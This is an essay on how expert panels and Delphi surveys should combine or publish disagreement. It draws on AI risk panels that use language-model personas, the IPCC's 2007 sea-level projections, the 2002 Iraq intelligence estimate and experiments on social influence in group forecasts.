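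In the ransomware results, the mean increase in risk lay above the middle half of the draws because a minority of very high values pulled it up. A median would not have reflected how high those values were. They may have come from a few alarmed experts or from the upper end of everyone's ranges, and the combined distribution alone doesn't show which.

The mixture preserves mistakes as well as minority views. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently because they overlooked the baseline, and another gave identical answers for every level of AI ability. Unless someone catches such answers in the discussion, they count as much as a well-founded minority view. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

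### Distance from the group is not error

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the others. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of the range given for each estimate and the distance of the expert's best guess from the group's mean. They called this the expert's "coherence to consensus". A score of 1 means the expert's ranges always got wider as the distance grew, and a score near 0 means there was no such pattern. The nine experts' scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

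The score is based on the idea that you should be less sure of yourself when equally informed people disagree with you. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that it treats the experts as rational people with equal access to information, and that all of them might be far from the truth. But panels recruit several experts because they don't all know the same things. Someone who has investigated dozens of ransomware cases has good reason to give a narrow range far from the group's mean, and would get a low score for it.

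The mean is also a poor measure of consensus when one estimate is extreme. In the hypothetical panel it is 14.6%, so the two members at 3% are nearly 12 percentage points from "consensus" even though they are in the middle of the majority. A low score is a reason to ask an expert for an explanation, but using it as a weight would be a mistake, because that would penalise confident dissent whether or not it was right.

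### Simulated experts

Nine experts each had to give 50 sets of estimates for a single scenario, which takes weeks or months. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with five written personas of cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describes combining such answers by a plain average.

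On the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities stayed within 6% of the human experts' on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. Their estimates also varied less than the human experts' did. Murray and colleagues note that the smaller variation could reflect genuine agreement or personas that were too alike. A second round, which usually changes the answers of human panels, did not improve the simulated experts' estimates.

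*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested the idea more thoroughly. In each panel, a single language model played five personas and the mediator who summarised each round. Since nobody knows the answers to most risk questions, Lorenz and Fritz first used questions that can be checked. They hid one AI system's success rate on a hacking benchmark and asked a panel to estimate it from the other systems' results. On three benchmarks, the estimates of panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98 and missed them by about 5 percentage points on average. Predicting the average of the other systems missed by 12 to 20 points. The panels lost most of their accuracy when Lorenz and Fritz withheld the names of the systems and benchmarks.

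These tests took a plain mean of one round of answers, with no feedback or revision. They therefore support pooling first answers, but they don't show that a simulated Delphi adds anything. The panels' uncertainty ranges were also less reliable, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies of human experts, two of them by SaferAI. In the earlier SaferAI pilot, the GPT-5.1 panel agreed more closely with one of the two human groups than the groups agreed with each other. The third study concerned how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under strong warming, both simulated panels estimated a rise of about 65 millimetres, while the human experts estimated 120. In general, the simulated panels matched people well on questions near known baselines but diverged from them on distant or open-ended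 questions, where panels are most needed.

### Five personas on one model

The gain from averaging depends on how independent the members' errors are, and five personas on one model share its training data and blind spots. In Lorenz and Fritz's rerun of the ransomware study, first-round estimates from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while those from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's feedback, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4.

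Personas on one model shouldn't count as independent experts. They are closer to one expert answering the same question five times. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure), five personas would be worth about 1.2 independent experts. Using several models should help more, but their errors probably overlap too, because companies train them on much of the same text.

Cooke's weights can help when models differ in quality. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found that equal averaging works well when every model in a pool is strong but becomes fragile when the pool includes unreliable ones, and that test questions can identify the unreliable models. No weighting scheme can correct a mistake that all members share.

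A simulated panel can lose a minority view, as happened on one question in the ransomware rerun. The briefing stated that 30% of victims pay and that the average payment is 550,000 dollars. The question asked about the size of the ransom. Four of the five Claude Opus 4.1 personas started from the product of the two figures, 165,000 dollars. The fifth started from 550,000, as the human experts had, and answered 575,000. The mediator reported that one expert was notably higher than the rest, and the fifth persona cut its estimate to 275,000 because the figure was an outlier. The GPT-5.1 panel split the same way, but the lone persona kept its figure and suggested that the others were confusing the size of a ransom with the chance of payment.

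Pooling the first answers wouldn't have corrected the Opus panel's estimate, since their median was $175,000 and their mean $254,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the problem, an ambiguously worded question, by reading each persona's answer and reasoning. When they asked again and specified the amount paid by victims who do pay, every persona on both models gave a first estimate within 6% of $550,000.

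## The case for publishing the disagreement

Lorenz and Fritz could fix their ambiguous ransom question because they had every persona's answer and reasoning. People who favour publishing disagreement want outside readers to have the same material. They think a panel should publish its members' views, including each minority estimate and the reasons for it. They accept a pooled figure as long as it doesn't replace those views.

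### When the disagreement matters to a decision

The hypothetical panel put the probability of a harmful event at 2%, 3%, 3%, 5% and 60%. Suppose the event would cost $100 million, and a regulator can prevent it by requiring a safety test. If the test costs $1 million, it is worth requiring when the probability of the event is above 1%. All five estimates are above 1%, so the regulator can require the test and ignore the disagreement.

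If the test costs 4 million, the probability has to be above 4% to justify it. Three estimates are now below that threshold and two are above it. The median, 3%, is too low to justify the test, but the mean, 14.6%, is high enough, so the decision depends on which of them is used to pool the estimates. A regulator who sees only the pooled figure can't tell whether the disagreement affects the decision.

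In a 1996 essay about climate experts, *When Is It Appropriate to Combine Expert Judgments?*, David Keith warned more generally that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. Four of the five members may agree because all four learned the same model of the problem. An analyst can avoid treating headcount as probability by working through the decision once for each member, as above, and reporting where the answers differ.

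The regulator still has to decide about the 4-million-dollar test, and any decision made after reading the five estimates implicitly gives the 60% some weight. Supporters of pooling would rather set that weight with a formula the organiser announced in advance. This is a good reason to print a pooled figure as well, but not to withhold the estimates behind it.

### Plural and conditional advice

Stirling, who has studied science advice and sat on advisory committees, argued in *Keep it complex* (2010) that experts should resist pressure to give one definitive answer when knowledge is uncertain. Stirling wants advice to be "plural and conditional", meaning that it sets out several reasonable interpretations of the evidence and ties each one to the assumptions and values behind it.

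In the hypothetical panel, the members might disagree about a safeguard. Suppose all five think the event has a 2% chance of happening if the safeguard works and a 65% chance if it fails. If a member gives failure a probability of q, that member's overall estimate is

p = 0.65q + 0.02(1 − q)

The member at 60% must then think the safeguard has a 92% chance of failing, while the other four put that chance between zero and about 5%. Whether the safeguard would fail is the panel's crux, a question whose answer would change the minds of people who disagree. The regulator can pay someone to test the safeguard, an option it would not have seen from any of the pooled figures. Few real disagreements will depend on a single question like this, but a panel won't find the ones that do unless it asks for conditional estimates.

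Stirling's best evidence comes from 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies. Many of the studies gave tiny uncertainty ranges or none, yet their results differed by many orders of magnitude and could support almost any ranking of the technologies. A minister who read only one study would not have known how much the results varied. But these were separate studies, and a panel whose members had discussed the evidence might have resolved some of the differences.

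Stirling also points to the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which publishes its members' conflicting recommendations and the reasons for them. The committee still sets one interest rate, so open disagreement doesn't prevent a decision. But its members make that decision themselves, whereas an expert panel usually advises someone else, who may know much less about the subject and has to weigh the competing reasons alone.

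Stirling accepts that ordinary risk estimates can work well for airline safety or familiar diseases. The argument is mainly about less familiar dangers, where the first warning may come from a dissenter. Stirling cites the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which at first seemed harmless. This example shows that dissenters can be right, but not how often, because nobody has counted the warnings that proved wrong.

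### Dissent and the credibility of agreement

Beatty and Moore (2010) argue in *Should We Aim for Consensus?* that a lack of unanimity is no reason to doubt a group of scientists, though many scientists worry that visible disagreement will lose them the public's trust. In Beatty and Moore's view, a conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the deliberation behind it, and deliberation improves when there is a minority that the others cannot dismiss. A group that insists on unanimity loses this benefit and has a reason to hide its members' differences.

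Beatty and Moore recommend "deliberative acceptance". It builds on the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's idea of joint acceptance, in which people agree to let a view stand as their group's view even if some of them don't personally believe it. Beatty and Moore want a persistent minority to remain visible, so that the group accurately reports how far its members agree. For instance, all five members of the hypothetical panel could accept 3% as the panel's figure if the report also gives the 60% estimate and the reasons for it.

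Publishing dissents also helps readers interpret a report that has none. Such a report is evidence that the members agreed, but only if they were willing to dissent and the panel would have published their dissent.

Giving panelists the right to publish a dissent is easier than making them willing to use it. From 1977 to 2013, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) convened panels of experts on disputed medical questions and allowed them to add minority reports. Dang (2023), in *Minority Reports*, notes that the panels produced more than 160 consensus reports and only three minority reports. The experts may have nearly always agreed, or some may have held back dissent because, as Dang observes, scientific norms strongly encourage consensus. Readers of the reports without a published dissent can't tell which.

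Committees have their own motives for hiding disagreement. Beatty, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Masking Expert Disagreement*, suggests that members may think the public is better off hearing one voice, as children supposedly are when their parents settle differences in private. They may also want to protect their standing as experts.

### Turoff's policy Delphi

Turoff (1975) explains in *The Policy Delphi* that the purpose of a policy Delphi is to draw out the "strongest possible opposing views" on a policy issue. He thought policy issues have no experts, only informed advocates and referees. Ten to fifty people answer anonymous questionnaires, and a small committee then uses the results to draft a policy. Some sponsors ask for a design that makes consensus unlikely.

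The work has six stages. The organisers first state the issue and set out the options. The participants take initial positions, which shows where they disagree, and then explain the assumptions and facts behind them. Next they judge one another's arguments, and finally they reconsider the options. This would take five rounds, but organisers usually reduce it to three or four by preparing the obvious issues and options themselves.

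Participants rate each option for desirability and feasibility, and each argument for importance and validity. Each scale has four points, none of them neutral, but participants can answer "no judgment". Turoff left out the neutral point to make people think an issue through until they could take a side. Participants often disagree about options they find desirable but unfeasible, and the discussion can produce new options.

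Turoff recommends a measure by Jerry Schneider for finding the most divisive items. The organisers calculate each subgroup's average rating, then add up the absolute differences between every pair of averages. If company researchers, academics and officials give a proposal average ratings of 1, 2 and 4, the differences are 1, 3 and 2, and the score is 6. Averages of 2, 2 and 3 give a score of 2. A facilitator can use the same idea with forecasts by following up the most divisive questions until the reasons for the disagreement are clear, whether or not the estimates change. Some organisers call this a dissent-based Delphi.

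Turoff reports that participants sometimes start out agreeing and end up disagreeing because they discover that the issue is more complicated than they thought. A facilitator measuring progress towards consensus would count that as a failure, even though the participants have learned something.

The method is a lot of work. The first questionnaire takes a month or more to prepare, and the second may be five to ten times as long, because participants who care about an issue write a great deal. Turoff also wants the organisers to find out whether people disagree because they lack information or because their interests differ. A rating scale can't show that, and Turoff concedes that people are not always aware of their own motives.

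### Who writes a minority report and who answers it

Dissenters write their own arguments in a minority report, whereas the organisers of a policy Delphi summarise everyone's. Dang describes the rules of the Many Smiles Collaboration, in which 21 laboratories tested whether facial expressions influence emotions. Its organisers deliberately recruited both believers and sceptics. The paper was to give the majority's view, and collaborators who had a substantial objection to the method, analysis or results could publish a dissent as a supplement.

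In the end nobody wrote one, because the main text could describe the remaining disagreements. The rule was still useful because it assured collaborators that they would get credit for their work even if they rejected the conclusion. Scientists who disagree with a joint paper usually have to take their names off it, and a dissenter from the Singapore Consensus faced much the same choice.

Dang would reserve minority reports for disagreements that the main text cannot resolve, and would require both sides to sign. Dang leaves the length and format open. A single sentence can give the dissenting estimate but has little room for the evidence, and a dissent as long as the main report may go unread. A sensible arrangement would put a short statement of the dissent beside the majority's finding in the summary and the full argument in an annex.

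The majority should see the dissent before finishing its own text. Dang quotes the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who found that an impressive dissent did more than anything else to make the author of a majority opinion refine and clarify a draft. Dang also cites the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, who expects committees to take more care not to overstate the evidence if they know a dissent may become public. In a policy Delphi, all participants reply to dissent by rating the arguments on every side.

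### Sea level and the ice sheets, 2007

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, had to decide how its 2007 report would treat the flow of glaciers into the sea, which experts could not agree how to model. Glaciers in Greenland and West Antarctica had recently sped up. In early 2002, much of the Larsen B ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula had broken up within weeks, and the glaciers behind it had begun to flow faster. Existing ice sheet models could not reproduce such events.

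The summary for policymakers projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, depending on emissions and the model. According to the heading above the figures, they excluded future rapid changes in ice flow. The range did include some faster flow. In the chapter behind the summary in IPCC (2007), the authors assumed that the recent acceleration would keep adding about a third of a millimetre a year, but they left out any further acceleration.

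The chapter also covers two other possibilities. If the recent acceleration was temporary, the projected rise would be 2 centimetres smaller. If ice flow increased in step with global temperature, the upper bound would be 10 to 20 centimetres higher, or roughly 76 centimetres instead of 59 in the highest emissions scenario. The authors stressed that they could not say how likely any of the three cases was. They added in the summary that larger values "cannot be excluded", in a passage that GRID-Arendal's *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century* quotes.

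Many readers noticed only the range. The top of the sea-level range in the 2001 report was 88 centimetres, and RealClimate (2007) complained that some newspapers had reported a cut from that figure to 59 centimetres, and others a cut to 43. But much of the difference came from a change in how the IPCC calculated uncertainty.

*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argued that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus had drawn attention to expected outcomes and away from extreme ones. The West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise sea level by about 5 metres. The IPCC's 2001 summary estimated its possible long-run contribution, but the 2007 summary gave no figure. Oppenheimer and colleagues thought the IPCC could have used other evidence, including structured interviews with experts, to fill the gap left by the models.

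A reply to their criticism, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), called several of their statements misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer later interviewed people involved for *The rapid disintegration of projections* (2012), and none of them mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. The interviewees mainly blamed new observations that had undermined the old models, but new writing teams and a new division into chapters had also made the uncertainty harder to handle.

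O'Reilly and colleagues also found that other IPCC authors, who assessed how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, had managed to print the full range of plausible results. In *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012), which reprints long extracts from the study, the climate scientist Judith Curry wrote that she would have preferred this for the ice sheets too. She wanted the report to include every plausible scenario, even those based on rough calculations, with some indication of how likely each one was.

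The IPCC had reason to be cautious, because a figure with little evidence behind it can mislead readers, as can a range that leaves something out. But the summary gave a number only for the part that the models could handle and described the rest in words, and readers remembered the number. The IPCC could have put the 76 centimetres in the same table and labelled it as an illustration whose likelihood it could not judge. An expert panel can do the same with a minority estimate.

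### The intelligence estimate on Iraq, 2002

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies completed a secret National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for the government, on Iraq's weapons. The estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), said in its opening paragraph that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. A note directly after this judgment refers readers to an "alternative view" from INR, the State Department's intelligence bureau.

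The alternative view appeared in a text box at the end of the key judgments. Most of the agencies thought that Iraq wanted a shipment of aluminium tubes for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. INR thought the tubes were far more likely to be for another purpose, probably artillery rockets. The Energy Department, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, also believed they were for conventional weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* recounts that, in the same estimate, INR called reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa "highly dubious".

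This was a good way to record a minority view. INR stated its view and reasons in its own name, and the majority's text referred readers to them. The dissenters were also right, since Iraq had no active nuclear weapons programme.

The CIA gave the public a different version, an unclassified white paper released one week before Congress was due to vote on the use of force (Carnegie Endowment, 2004). A Senate committee later found that the white paper omitted key dissents and overstated what the agencies knew about Iraq's alleged stockpiles. In one place it included threatening language that was not in the secret estimate. The committee concluded that removing the caveats had "misrepresented their judgments to the public", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*.

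The agencies began work on the white paper in May 2002, months before senators asked for the estimate, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*. A draft existed in July, according to Prados's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*. The white paper was therefore not simply a shortened version of the estimate. Members of Congress could read the secret estimate, but few read all 92 pages. Some later documents, including a CIA analysis of Iraq's December 2002 weapons declaration, also omitted INR's doubts about the uranium reports.

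National Journal (2006) reported that President George W. Bush received a one-page summary of the estimate in early October 2002, and that the summary mentioned the State and Energy departments' view of the tubes. If the dissent fitted on that page, it would have fitted in the white paper, so lack of space did not justify leaving it out. But printing a dissent may achieve little, since Bush received the summary and still went to war the following March.

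INR did not dissent from the estimate's claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which was also wrong. Publishing disagreement can't expose a mistake that everyone on the panel shares.

### Choosing which dissents to print

The usual objection to printing minority views is false balance, the impression that two positions have equal support because they appear side by side. On a panel as large as the one run by Saeri and colleagues, a lone dissenter would be one of 272 experts. Dang cites evidence that even modest scientific dissent can weaken public support for environmental policy. A panel can reduce the problem by stating how many members hold each view, although those numbers don't give the probability that a view is correct.

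Dang doubts that minority reports would give fringe views a platform, because members who respond to reasons will work out which objections are legitimate. This puts a lot of trust in whoever chose the members. If the panel includes a crank, the others may recognise that, but they may equally mistake a well-informed outsider for one.

Interested parties could also use a dissent to delay regulation, much as tobacco companies used doubts about the harm of smoking. Dang considers this the most pressing objection and wants dissenters to sign their names, but admits that signatures won't help a field that special interests have already captured. Signing can also put a dissenter's career at risk. During a 2003 British review of genetically modified crops, which reported divergent views openly, the minutes recorded covert attempts to damage Stirling's career. An employee of an AI company who thinks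 its products are dangerous may need the anonymity that a Delphi survey provides. As a compromise, the facilitator could verify each dissenter's identity and publish their financial interests without their name.

A single agreed answer is no safer from interested parties than a published disagreement. In Stirling's experience, definitive statements are the most vulnerable to political manipulation, because pressure on them is harder to see. The white paper on Iraq is an example.

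Others object that a report full of dissents is useless to the people who need it. After Stirling and colleagues mapped leading science advisers' views on genetically modified crops in 1999, several British civil servants told them that such results would be "absolutely no use", but the responsible minister, Mo Mowlam, saw their value at once. Oppenheimer gave a similar answer to the worry that such reports are confusing. He told Peck (2007), in *Climate scientist questions consensus process*, that the IPCC should trust policymakers with important details. One minister's reaction is weak evidence, though, and the researchers were there to explain the results to Mowlam.

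Dissents might also become routine. The three minority reports from the NIH are evidence against this, but the US Supreme Court was usually unanimous until the 1940s and now divides in most cases. A panel that wants its dissents read therefore needs a threshold for printing them. A minimum number of supporters is easy to apply, but it would exclude a dissent from the one member who has read the accident report. Better criteria are whether the dissent has survived discussion, whether others can check the reasons given for it, and whether accepting it would change what the reader should do.

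Whether the last condition holds depends on the decision. If the regulator's safety test costs 1 million dollars, it is worth requiring under all five estimates, and the 60% estimate can go in an annex. If the test costs 4 million, the 60% estimate belongs in the summary next to the median, because the test is worth requiring at 60% but not at the median.

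## Whether members move towards the truth or towards the majority

A panel that publishes only the dissents that survive discussion assumes that discussion removes wrong dissents more often than right ones. People who favour working towards agreement assume much the same. Supporters of pooling suspect that members mostly move towards whatever the others said, in which case their first answers may be worth more than their last. Researchers have tested this by giving people anonymous feedback and checking who changes their answer and in which direction.

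Estimates usually draw together in these experiments, but convergence is not the same as a gain in accuracy. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, use an identity that separates the two. For estimates x₁ to xₙ with mean m, and a true value t,

(m − t)² = average of (xᵢ − t)² − average of (xᵢ − m)²

The left side is the squared error of the group's mean. The right side is the members' average squared error minus their diversity, a measure of spread.

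The five members who estimated 90, 110, 150, 200 and 250 when the true answer was 100 had a mean estimate of 160, so the equation is 3,600 = 7,040 − 3,440. If they all move halfway to the mean, they agree more closely and their average squared error falls from 7,040 to 4,460. But the mean is still 160, so its squared error is still 3,600. An experiment that shows members becoming more accurate after feedback therefore doesn't show that the panel's mean became more accurate.

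### Delphi against a simple average

The most cited evidence for Delphi is a tally of experiments in Rowe and Wright's *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). The experiments compared Delphi's final answers with simple averages of answers from people who never interacted or from the Delphi panel's own first round. Delphi was more accurate in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with no substantial difference in another two.

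The 12 results in Delphi's favour are weaker than they sound. In Rowe and Wright's 2001 breakdown, only five studies reported significant gains in accuracy over the rounds, and two of those may have analysed the same data. In another five, Delphi was better more often than not, or by a margin that was not statistically significant.

The remaining two studies found improvement only under certain conditions. In the 1971 study of computing staff and naval personnel, panels improved only on questions in their own fields. Parenté and colleagues (1984) found that panels got better at predicting when an event might occur but not whether it would. Panels on AI answer both kinds of question, and the one that usually matters for catastrophes is whether they will occur.

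The two losses in accuracy were fairly clear. Gustafson and colleagues (1973) found that Delphi panels were less accurate than their own first-round averages on seven of eight items. Boje and Murnighan (1982) found that panels got worse on three of four.

A tally also can't show why a second round helps, because people who answer a question twice may improve just by thinking again. Boje and Murnighan, and Parenté and colleagues, tested this with control groups that re-estimated without any feedback, and found the feedback superfluous or even harmful. Rowe and Wright reply that most such experiments gave members only means or medians, with no arguments. That is a fair defence of Delphi as its designers intended it, but it means the tally is clearer evidence for asking people a second time than for showing them the others' answers.

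Most of the participants were students, which may have put Delphi at a disadvantage. Riggs (1983) had students forecast the margins of college football games, and Delphi helped more with a game they knew more about. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* adds that validation studies are few and often leave out the relevant conditions. A later experiment, *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets*, also found Delphi more accurate than a simple average of first answers. Prediction markets, in which people bet on the answer, improved little on that average.

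### Reasons without averages

Rowe and Wright (1996) tested which kind of feedback helps. Participants forecast economic and political events and later revised their forecasts. Some received no feedback, some saw the group's means and medians, and some read other people's reasons but saw no averages.

Accuracy improved most among the people who read reasons. They changed their forecasts less readily than the others, but when they did, they tended to move towards the right answer. People in the other two conditions made larger changes, which did not tend to make them more accurate. Rowe and Wright concluded that information changes opinions less strongly than social pressure does, but more effectively.

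Social pressure can't be the whole explanation, though, because the people who received no feedback had no majority to follow and still changed their answers more readily than those who read reasons. Some of the movement in any Delphi is probably just people reconsidering on their own, and reading reasons may have made people less inclined to change their answers as well as informing them.

This is the most encouraging result in the literature for a minority. The fifth member of the hypothetical panel estimated 60% when the others estimated between 2% and 5%. That member would have read the arguments against 60% without learning that the median was 3%.

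### Football forecasts scored by pundits

Later experiments were less encouraging. In *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures* (2005), Rowe, Wright and McColl examined whether majority influence, expertise and confidence lead panel members to revise their judgments. In *Does the Delphi process lead to increased accuracy in group-based judgmental forecasts* (2011), Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues asked whether Delphi improves forecasts or only brings the forecasters into agreement, a question close to Sackman's old complaint. Among their participants, who forecast Australian rules football matches, those with low confidence and those in the minority changed their forecasts most. Adding written reasons had little effect.

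Forecasts with better reasons tended to be more accurate, so the reasons contained useful information, but the other members made little use of it. This is discouraging for Delphi, which relies on dissenters being able to persuade the rest with good arguments.

However, the football researchers judged which forecasts were "better" by comparing them with the expectations of expert pundits rather than the match results, as Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) explain in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*. This is a reasonable way to judge how well people reason, because an upset can make a sensible forecast fail. But it is a poor way to judge minorities, because a lone forecaster who correctly expected the upset would have counted as wrong. The study can therefore show whether members moved towards expert opinion, but not whether they moved towards the truth.

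### Virtuous opinion change

Bolger, Rowe and colleagues call a revision "virtuous" if it makes an answer more accurate. They recruited 252 people online and asked each ten yes-or-no questions about the news, such as whether the British prime minister Theresa May would face a vote of no confidence. Participants answered, gave a reason and rated their confidence. They then read 6 to 18 other answers with reasons and could revise their own.

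The other answers came from 30 earlier participants, so the researchers could choose what each new participant saw. They always showed a two-to-one majority against the participant's own answer. They scored the answers against what actually happened.

Even with that majority against them, participants changed at most a little over one answer in ten. Changes for the better and for the worse roughly cancelled out. Accuracy gains did not depend on the size of the group or on whether its members offered varied reasons. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were more likely to change their answers, but, unlike in the football study, less confident people were not.

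Everyone faced an opposing majority, whether they were right or wrong, so its size was no guide to the correct answer and only the arguments could help. Most participants had started with the right answer on eight of the questions, and opinion was evenly split on the other two. Since more people started out right than wrong, if changes to right and wrong answers were about equally common, people who were wrong must have changed somewhat more often than people who were right. The correct answer therefore had some influence, but not enough to improve the overall result.

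The same figures suggest how an ordinary Delphi could appear to work better than it does. The majority was usually right on these questions, so participants who saw the real split and followed the majority would have become more accurate on average. This would have looked like learning, but it would have made them less accurate on any question where the minority was right. Delphi could therefore have a good average record even if members were just following the majority, and we can infer little from that record about how it performs when a dissenter is right.

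Bolger, Rowe and colleagues don't think their experiment settles the matter for real panels, where opinions tend to shift much more between rounds. Their participants were not specialists and gave yes-or-no answers, which can't shift partway. An expert giving a probability can drop from 60% to 40%, and many small concessions like this can add up to a large change in the panel's result.

### Members who leave

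Spread can also narrow because dissenters drop out, so a panel can seem to converge when nobody has changed their mind. In *Delphi with feedback of rationales*, Belton, Wright and colleagues cite evidence that when many members leave a Delphi, those with dissenting views are more likely to be among them. If the fifth member of the hypothetical panel leaves after the first round and the others keep their estimates, the mean falls from 14.6% to 3.25%, and the gap between the highest and lowest estimates shrinks from 58 percentage points to 3.

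An organiser can check whether the members who left held different views from those who stayed by comparing the two groups' first answers. This would be worth doing in any large survey of AI risk, since the one run by Saeri and colleagues lost 58 of its 272 members before the end.

Belton and colleagues found little evidence that pages of reasons drive people away in panels of up to 19, a worry that may lead some organisers to circulate only a median. They analysed the same 252 participants, whose median rating of the workload was 53 out of 100, about the same as for ordinary computer tasks. At least 80% rated their enjoyment and interest above the midpoint of the scale. However, people in the largest groups showed some signs of skimming when the reasons were varied, and real experts write longer reasons than these participants did.

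### Swiss students and the mean

Lorenz and colleagues tested what happens when people see one another's estimates and nothing else. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders there had been in 2006. The students answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw nothing for two of the questions, the group's mean for another two, and everyone's individual estimates for the other two. The researchers paid the students for accurate answers, so the students had no financial reason to conform.

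When the students could see the others' answers, their estimates became much more similar, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The students also became more confident. The true value tended to fall near the edge of the narrowed range of estimates or outside it. To someone who has commissioned a panel, the narrow range and the members' confidence make the result look more reliable than it is.

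The experiment's result depends on which average one uses, though it is often cited as proof that social influence ruins collective judgement. The students' first estimates were heavily skewed, with most too low and a few enormously too high. The true number of assaults in 2006 was 9,272, while the median of the first estimates was 4,000 and the arithmetic mean was 135,051.

Because of this skew, Lorenz and colleagues measured the group's error with the geometric mean of the estimates, which was 6,039 for assaults. On all six questions, the geometric mean was too low and the arithmetic mean, which the students received as feedback, was too high. Students who moved towards the arithmetic mean therefore tended to raise the geometric mean, bringing it closer to the truth.

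Lorenz and colleagues report that the group's error fell slightly, especially when students saw the mean. That improvement came from two opposite biases and doesn't show that the students learned anything. If the questions had produced geometric means that were too high, the same behaviour would have made the groups less accurate.

### A more favourable experiment

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They randomly assigned people to a decentralised network, a centralised network or a control group, and gave them tasks that included estimating the number of gumballs in a jar. In the decentralised network, everyone was connected to the same number of others. In the centralised network, a few people had far more influence than the rest. Members of the control group revised their answers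 without seeing anyone else's.

Becker's 2018 dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, includes the experiment and reports that social influence made the average estimate more accurate in decentralised networks. In centralised networks, the result depended on how accurate the most influential people were. The dissertation adds a second experiment, on financial forecasts, and concludes that under the right conditions influence can improve the accuracy of both individuals and groups.

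A little algebra shows what a decentralised group needs in order to improve. Suppose everyone sees the group's mean m, and member i moves a share aᵢ of the way towards it. The new mean is

m′ = m − cov(a, x)

where cov(a, x) is the covariance between how far people move and how high their estimates are. If everyone moves by the same share, the covariance is zero and the mean stays where it was. If the people with high estimates move furthest, the mean falls. That is an improvement when the mean was too high to begin with, and a loss when it was too low. For the average to get better, the people on the wrong side have to give way more than the people on the right side, as the theory of errors assumes.

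Centralisation alone doesn't explain why the two teams disagreed. In Zurich, every student contributed equally to the mean that the group saw, so no one was more central than anyone else. In *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, Centola (2022) calls centralisation the key network property for the accuracy of crowds. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four sets of experimental data with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of influence depends on centralisation and the distribution of the first estimates together.

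Skewed estimates are common. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, first answers to 32 questions had a long tail of very high outliers, much like those of the Zurich students. An AI panel can expect a similar tail when it asks for a quantity with no upper limit, such as the cost of an attack or the number of years until a milestone.

### The fifth member gives way

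The hypothetical panel's estimates of 2%, 3%, 3%, 5% and 60% are skewed as well, and the choice of feedback affects the result even if nobody learns anything. If the facilitator circulates the median, 3%, and all five members move halfway towards it, the mean falls from 14.6% to 8.8%. If the facilitator circulates the mean instead and they move halfway towards that, the mean stays at 14.6% but the median rises from 3% to 8.8%.

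An organiser can reduce this problem by circulating the same kind of average that the report will publish. If everyone then moves the same fraction of the way towards it, the published figure doesn't change. Lorenz and colleagues instead showed students one kind of mean and measured accuracy with another.

This precaution doesn't help when only the dissenter moves. The fifth member's drop to 10% lowers the mean from 14.6% to 4.6% even if no new evidence prompted it. The new mean is more accurate than the old one only if the true probability is below 9.6%, the midpoint between the two, and the panel's figures don't show whether it is.

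Which members change their estimates can help show whether they are responding to information or to the majority. If the fifth member describes in the feedback an accident report that the others haven't read, at least some of the other four should raise their estimates. If the four describe a safeguard that the fifth member didn't know about, the fifth should lower their estimate. If both sides have useful information, both should move. If only the fifth member moves, they may have learned about the safeguard or they may have followed the majority, and the facilitator should ask them which it was before reporting that the panel has converged.

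### Feedback that protects an informed minority

Anonymity alone does not remove the pressure to conform. In *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, people saw only a summary of the group's answers and still influenced one another substantially. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, conclude from research in social psychology that members of anonymous panels still face pressure to agree.

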